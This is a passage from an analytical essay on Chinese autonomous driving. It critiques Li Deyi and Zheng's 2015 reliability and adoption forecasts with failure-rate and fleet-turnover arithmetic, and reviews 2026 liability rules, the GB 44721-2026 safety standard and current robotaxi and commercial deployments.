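| Independent failures, two-out-of-three vote | about 300 |
| 5% common failures, and the car knows which method is right | about 500 |
| 5% common failures, two-out-of-three vote | about 770 |
| Li and Zheng's human driver | 1,000 |

Redundancy is still worth having, since even 770 failures per million is a thirteenth of the rate for one method alone. But that is only slightly better than the rate for Li and Zheng's human driver. The 5% is an invented figure, and the team could have measured the real one in the two-thirds stage by recording how often the paired sensors failed together.

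The calculation also treats the three methods as interchangeable. Satellite navigation can locate a car but can't detect a pedestrian, so at most two methods can detect one, and if they disagree there is no majority. The calculation leaves out mistakes in the decision module, which can misjudge another driver even when every sensor works perfectly.

The comparison with people is also unclear, because Li and Zheng explain their figure of one in 1,000 in two very different ways, as one trip in 1,000 that earns the driver penalty points or as one hour in 1,000 with an accident. By the second definition, a professional who drives 2,000 hours a year would have two accidents a year, which seems far too many for an experienced driver. The figures for the sensors and for aircraft have no unit, so it isn't clear that one in a million is better than one in 1,000 in any sense that matters on the road.

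Testing could in principle show that a car fails less than once in a million hours, but not on the scale available to Li. Showing this with 95% confidence would take about three million hours without a failure. At 50 km/h, that is 150 million km, or about two thirds of the 220 million km of autonomous test driving that Xinhua reports for all of China by August 2026.

Li and Zheng accepted that no level of reliability, even one failure in ten billion, would eliminate accidents. But their claim to have surpassed human drivers was premature. In September 2026, nine Chinese government agencies set a goal for automated vehicles to be substantially safer than human drivers by 2030, according to the online guide *Chinese Automated Driving Standards* (2026).

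### Who is liable

Li and Zheng expected driverless vehicles to raise ethical questions and require new traffic rules, but not to change liability much. They thought liability would still generally lie with the manufacturer or the person responsible for the vehicle, depending on the case.

The rules on compensation after a crash are close to this in 2026. *Chinese Automated Driving Standards* summarises guidance that the Supreme People's Court issued in September. Under it, courts apply the existing civil code and road traffic law, and victims can sue the manufacturer or seller if a defect caused the crash. If a defect and a driver's mistake together cause a crash in a car with driver assistance, victims can pursue both parties.

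A draft revision of China's road traffic law, which legislators first considered in August 2026, would make the manufacturer or importer responsible for traffic violations committed while the automatic system is active. MLex's *China seeks feedback on road-safety law revision covering autonomous vehicles* (2026) notes an exception for companies that can prove the system was not involved. The person who would receive penalty points in an ordinary car would therefore no longer receive them by default.

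Dual control fits this draft awkwardly because the draft distinguishes between an active and an inactive system, while Li wanted the system to keep working as the person drove. If both were steering just before a car crossed a solid line, investigators would need to know whose command the car had followed. China has required automated vehicles to record driving data since January 2026, which should help, but only if the records separate the person's commands from the system's.

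### Safety arguments and the 2027 standard

In his 2019 talk, Li asked the government to set safety standards as early as possible, including an allowable failure rate and the automation levels permitted in trials on public highways. China has now issued a mandatory standard, GB 44721-2026, for Level 3 and Level 4 systems. The state standards authorities have approved it, and it takes effect on 1 July 2027, according to Xinhua's *China unveils safety standard for autonomous driving systems* (2026), on the Henan provincial government's website.

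The standard requires an automated system to be at least as safe as a competent, attentive human driver. This is more demanding than matching the average driver, who is sometimes tired or looking at a phone. But this comparison, like Li and Zheng's figures, leaves open how to measure the human driver's performance.

*China Unveils First Mandatory Standards for L3, L4 Autonomous Driving* (Xiao and Ge, 2026) reports that manufacturers will need a safety dossier for each new model, describing how the system works, what risks it creates and how the company has reduced them. A 17-page appendix sets out what to include. Li Jun, the Tsinghua engineer, calls this the era of the "safety case", an approach first used in the offshore oil, aviation and nuclear industries. In Sina Auto's *中国工程院院士李骏：自动驾驶安全进入Safety Case时代* (2026), he lists what a company must explain: why the system is safe within its intended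 conditions, what data support that claim, what assumptions it depends on and what risk remains.

Li and Zheng's calculation would do badly under such a review. An assessor would ask on which roads each method fails once in 100, what counts as a failure, and what evidence shows that the failures are independent. The testing sequence would do better because it produces evidence about each part of the system. The standard also requires simulation, which the 2015 sequence lacks, and brings in outsiders later. SESEC's *China Issues First Mandatory Standard for L3/L4 Automated Driving System* describes three checks: a review of the company's safety management, an audit of the dossier, and third-party tests of the automated system itself.

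The largest addition concerns safety after the sale. Li Deyi's sequence ends when the complete system passes on open roads. In July 2026, 热点聚焦 reported, Li Jun argued that passing a factory test is no longer enough, because sensors age and drift out of calibration, rare situations keep turning up, and a software update can change how the car makes decisions. He wants manufacturers to be able to show at any time that a car is still safe, and to correct it if it isn't. The new standard makes companies responsible for safety throughout a vehicle's life, including updates and the response to accidents.

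This would also affect Li's plan to teach a car a new city by swapping its driving memory, because the manufacturer would have to show that the car was still safe after the swap.

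## When Li said driverless vehicles would arrive

Li's most specific forecast was that more than 80% of vehicles on the road would drive themselves by about 2025. This was far too high, and simple arithmetic could have ruled it out at the time. He was more accurate in predicting that driverless vehicles would start in commercial work and on fixed routes. His statements about timing are easy to misread because he used similar words for driver assistance, vehicles on fixed routes and self-driving traffic in general.

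### From gradual improvement to 80% by 2025

In the Baidu talk, Li recommended gradual improvement and gave no date for driverless cars. He mentioned that Nissan had just dropped a plan for cars without a steering wheel or pedals and was introducing more practical safety technology instead.

Li probably gave the talk between May 2014 and mid-2015. Alibaba Cloud's translation is undated, but Li mentioned Google's cars without steering wheels, which Google first showed in May 2014. He also shared the stage with Yu Kai, who launched Baidu's driverless project in 2013 and led research there until June 2015, according to the World Economic Forum's *Yu Kai*.

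By the end of 2015 he was much bolder. Li and Zheng wrote that by about 2025 more than 80% of vehicles on the road would drive themselves, and that people would occasionally drive by hand just for pleasure. Professional drivers and private car ownership would gradually disappear. The remark about pleasure rules out counting Level 2 cars, since a person supervising one is still working as its driver. Li and Zheng did not say whether they meant China or the whole world.

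They thought the technology was basically mature. They saw driver assistance as one step away from automating individual driving tasks, and that automation as one step away from full autonomy. They expected engineers to take both steps sooner than people predicted, partly because they estimated that a car could fail as rarely as an aircraft. The article does not discuss how slowly people replace their cars, which would have delayed adoption even if the predictions about the technology had been right. The IEEE, an international engineering association, did not expect driverless cars to make up 75% of all vehicles until 2040.

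### "Already here" in 2016

A year later, Zhejiang Online asked Li whether the age of intelligent driving was still far off. He said it had already arrived. More than 60% of the Beijing metro ran automatically, he said, although a driver sat in the cab to deal with emergencies. He also cited automatic parking in private cars, port vehicles on fixed routes between ship and warehouse, airport shuttles, and his own staff shuttle at the Yutong plant.

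Most of this was true, but it is little help in judging the forecast for 2025. A metro train runs on rails and doesn't have to avoid pedestrians stepping out from between parked cars. Automatic parking works at walking pace, and the driver remains responsible. The port vehicles and shuttles are closer to driverless cars, but they run on controlled sites.

Li also described tractors that ploughed by satellite navigation in Xinjiang and in Beidahuang, a farming region in the north-east. He imagined supervising a hundred of them from home, checking only for the ones with problems. Ploughing suits early automation because the tractor follows a straight line across an empty field.

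### No revised date

Li's later statements are less specific. In *自动驾驶量产的难点分析及展望*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2018) wrote that mass production of self-driving vehicles was coming, but the abstract gives no year. They named three technical obstacles: controlling the vehicle electronically, supplying enough energy, and driving cognition. They recommended starting with specific uses, a position closer to the Baidu talk than to the 80% forecast.

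*Research on Development Strategy of Unmanned Driving Technology* (Yang, Gao and colleagues, 2018) recommended more research on the same three problems, citing Li's paper and another article he published that year, "Future car in my eyes". In that article Li described four ways for a person and a wheeled robot to share the driving: the person drives while the robot learns, the robot drives while the person supervises, the robot learns to drive alone, or the robot teaches the person. He gave no dates for these either.

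*2018全球自动驾驶* (邓, 2019) described 2018 as a year of excitement and anxiety for the industry, after two years of inflated expectations. Companies were spending heavily but still could not deploy self-driving vehicles safely or sell them on a large scale. Li told the Shanghai conference in 2019 that companies should mass-produce only Level 4 vehicles. This was advice about what to build, not a prediction of when it would be ready.

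There is no record of Li withdrawing the 2025 forecast or replacing it with a later one. Yu Kai, who had agreed with Li at Baidu about the rider and the horse, gave his own forecast in January 2025. He expected hands-off driving in three years, widespread eyes-off driving two years after that, and full autonomy by roughly 2035, according to TechNode's *China's Horizon Robotics envisions offering truly hands-off driving in three years* (2025). Yu runs Horizon Robotics, which sells chips and software for automated driving, so he has a commercial reason to be optimistic. Even so, his date for full autonomy is ten years later than Li's date for 80% of traffic.

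### What the forecast required of car sales

A forecast about all vehicles on the road is much harder to meet than one about new cars, because most cars on the road in any year are several years old. In a blue book on automated driving in China, 赵, 崔 and 刘 (2026) report that buyers bought 12.8 million new-energy passenger cars in 2025, or 54% of retail sales. Total retail sales were therefore about 23.7 million.

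If sales were the same every year and each car lasted 15 years, about 356 million cars would be on the road, and 80% of them would be 285 million. But only 237 million cars would have been sold in the ten years from 2016 to 2025. Even if every car sold from January 2016 had been driverless, driverless cars would have made up only 67% of those on the road by the end of 2025.

The result depends on how long cars last. If a car lasts *L* years, the self-driving share of new sales had to average 0.8 × *L* / 10 over the ten years.

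| Life of each car | Required share of new sales, 2016–2025 |
|---|---:|
| 10 years | 80% |
| 12 years | 96% |
| 12.5 years | 100% |
| 15 years | 120% (impossible) |

No carmaker was selling a self-driving car at the start of 2016, so a gradual rise is more realistic. If self-driving cars' share of new sales had risen steadily from zero to 100% over the decade, and cars lasted 15 years, a third of the cars on the road would have been self-driving at the end of 2025. If every new car after that had been self-driving, the share on the road would have passed 80% in 2033.

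China's car fleet was growing, which made the target a little easier to reach because more of the cars would be new. But even if the fleet doubled in ten years, owners would have had to scrap at least 60% of the cars they had in 2015, and every new car would have had to be driverless.

Li and Zheng could have meant 80% of traffic rather than 80% of registered vehicles. This reading fits their expectation that people would share cars instead of owning them, since a shared car spends more of the day on the road. If each driverless car travelled five times as far as an ordinary one, 44% of the fleet could provide 80% of the traffic. If cars lasted 15 years, reaching that share would still have required two thirds of all new cars from 2016 onwards to be self-driving. The forecast therefore could not have been met on any reasonable reading, however quickly the technology improved.

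### Driver assistance in private cars

Driver assistance spread quickly. Zhang Jian and colleagues report that the share of China's new-energy cars with Level 2 systems rose from 7.3% in 2019 to 50% in the first half of 2024. Li Keqiang of Tsinghua told an industry forum that the share for new vehicles of all kinds was nearly 65% in 2025, according to the Internet Info Agency (2026). For new passenger cars in 2026 the figure is 70.5%, and 34.2% have a more advanced Level 2 system that follows a navigation route.

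These are shares of new-car sales, and the share of cars on the road is much lower. Even if 65% of the new cars sold each year from 2021 to 2025 had Level 2, which overstates the earlier years, they would make up only about 22% of a fleet whose cars last 15 years.

Many owners also leave the system switched off. 赵 and colleagues find that people use Level 2 functions rarely and for short distances, because they find them complicated, don't trust them or see little benefit. They also cite Horizon, whose customers reportedly use its most advanced system for nearly half the distance they drive. But Horizon supported the blue book, and people who chose an expensive option are more likely to use it, so the first finding probably describes ordinary drivers better.

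Li and Zheng had not expected this growth. In 2015 they said they were not optimistic about making private cars intelligent.

Unsupervised driving in private cars has barely begun. In December 2025, China approved two Level 3 models, Changan's Deepal SL03 and BAIC's Arcfox Alpha S. One is designed for motorways and the other for congested city traffic. Zhang Jian and colleagues describe their use as a trial in designated parts of Beijing and Chongqing.

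### Why Li expected commercial vehicles first

Li and Zheng expected companies to operate intelligent commercial vehicles before individuals bought intelligent cars. Their main reason was that the hardware for each wheeled robot cost about one million yuan. They also argued that disruptive products usually start in a simple form at the edge of a market and then change its rules. They singled out rapid-transit buses, community shuttles, sightseeing vehicles and freight.

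The saving on drivers' wages strengthens their case. Suppose the hardware lasts five years and a driver costs 100,000 yuan a year, an invented figure. A bus that runs two shifts a day would save 200,000 yuan a year, just enough to pay for the equipment over its lifetime. Private owners who drive themselves would save no wages. But most Chinese cities still require a safety operator in commercial self-driving vehicles, according to 赵 and colleagues, and paying that operator would cancel much of the bus company's saving.

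Pony.ai has since brought the total cost of its 2027 robotaxi, including the car, below 230,000 yuan, less than a quarter of Li and Zheng's figure for the hardware. Some lidars now cost less than 1,000 yuan, whereas early ones cost tens of thousands. Li and Zheng had expected the price of a complete vehicle to have no upper limit as the industry boomed.

Cheaper sensors partly explain why Li and Zheng were too pessimistic about private cars. A family that would never pay a million yuan for a driverless car can afford a car with driver assistance, and some Level 2 functions are now available in cars costing less than 100,000 yuan. Private cars came first by a wide margin in the number of vehicles with some automation. Li and Zheng were right only about vehicles that drive without human supervision.

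### Driverless vehicles at work in 2026

Driverless vehicles have succeeded most clearly in places without ordinary traffic. At the Yimin open-cast mine in Inner Mongolia, six people remotely monitor 100 driverless trucks, which is close to what Li imagined for his tractors. Zhao and colleagues estimate that this saves more than 150 million yuan a year. At some ports and factory sites, vehicles routinely run without safety operators.

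Public roads are harder, and operators usually simplify the task. Pony.ai and KargoBot run freight convoys in which driverless lorries follow a lead vehicle. Small delivery vans avoid the problem of passenger safety, and one maker, Zelos, has them in more than 300 cities worldwide. In 2025, public bodies invited bids for 1,676 driverless street-cleaning vehicles. Driverless buses, which Li and Zheng listed first, operate regularly in Beijing, Suzhou and Shenzhen, among other cities.

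Robotaxis are the best test of the broader forecast because they carry people through ordinary city traffic. The blue book gives these fleets for the three leading Chinese companies:

- Baidu's Apollo Go: more than 1,000 vehicles
- Pony.ai: more than 1,700 in May 2026
- WeRide: about 1,300 in April 2026

Together that is about 4,000 vehicles, some of which operate abroad. Chinese buyers purchase that many new cars in about an hour and a half. The blue book does not give the number of the 4,000 that run without a safety operator, which only some districts allow.

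The robotaxis still drive differently from people. In heavy mixed traffic they tend to be too cautious, braking hard and making unnecessary lane changes. In *迈向人机共生的人工智能*, Ku (2025) reports that Level 4 vehicles failed a driving test modelled on the Turing test, in which a machine passes if people can't tell it from a human. Ku submitted the paper in September 2023, so newer vehicles might do better. Passing would not prove that a car was safe, since many human drivers are dangerous.

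Hardware is no longer the main obstacle to larger fleets. Pony.ai says it makes a monthly operating profit on each vehicle in Guangzhou and Shenzhen, but this depends on dense demand and high fares, and 赵 and colleagues doubt that companies can do the same in smaller cities. Li Keqiang said in April 2026 that the industry as a whole was still losing money. A single fault can also stop many vehicles at once. A system fault in Wuhan stopped nearly 100 Apollo Go robotaxis, which made regulators more wary of expansion. If 80% of the cars on the road used the same software, a similar fault could stop most of a city's traffic.
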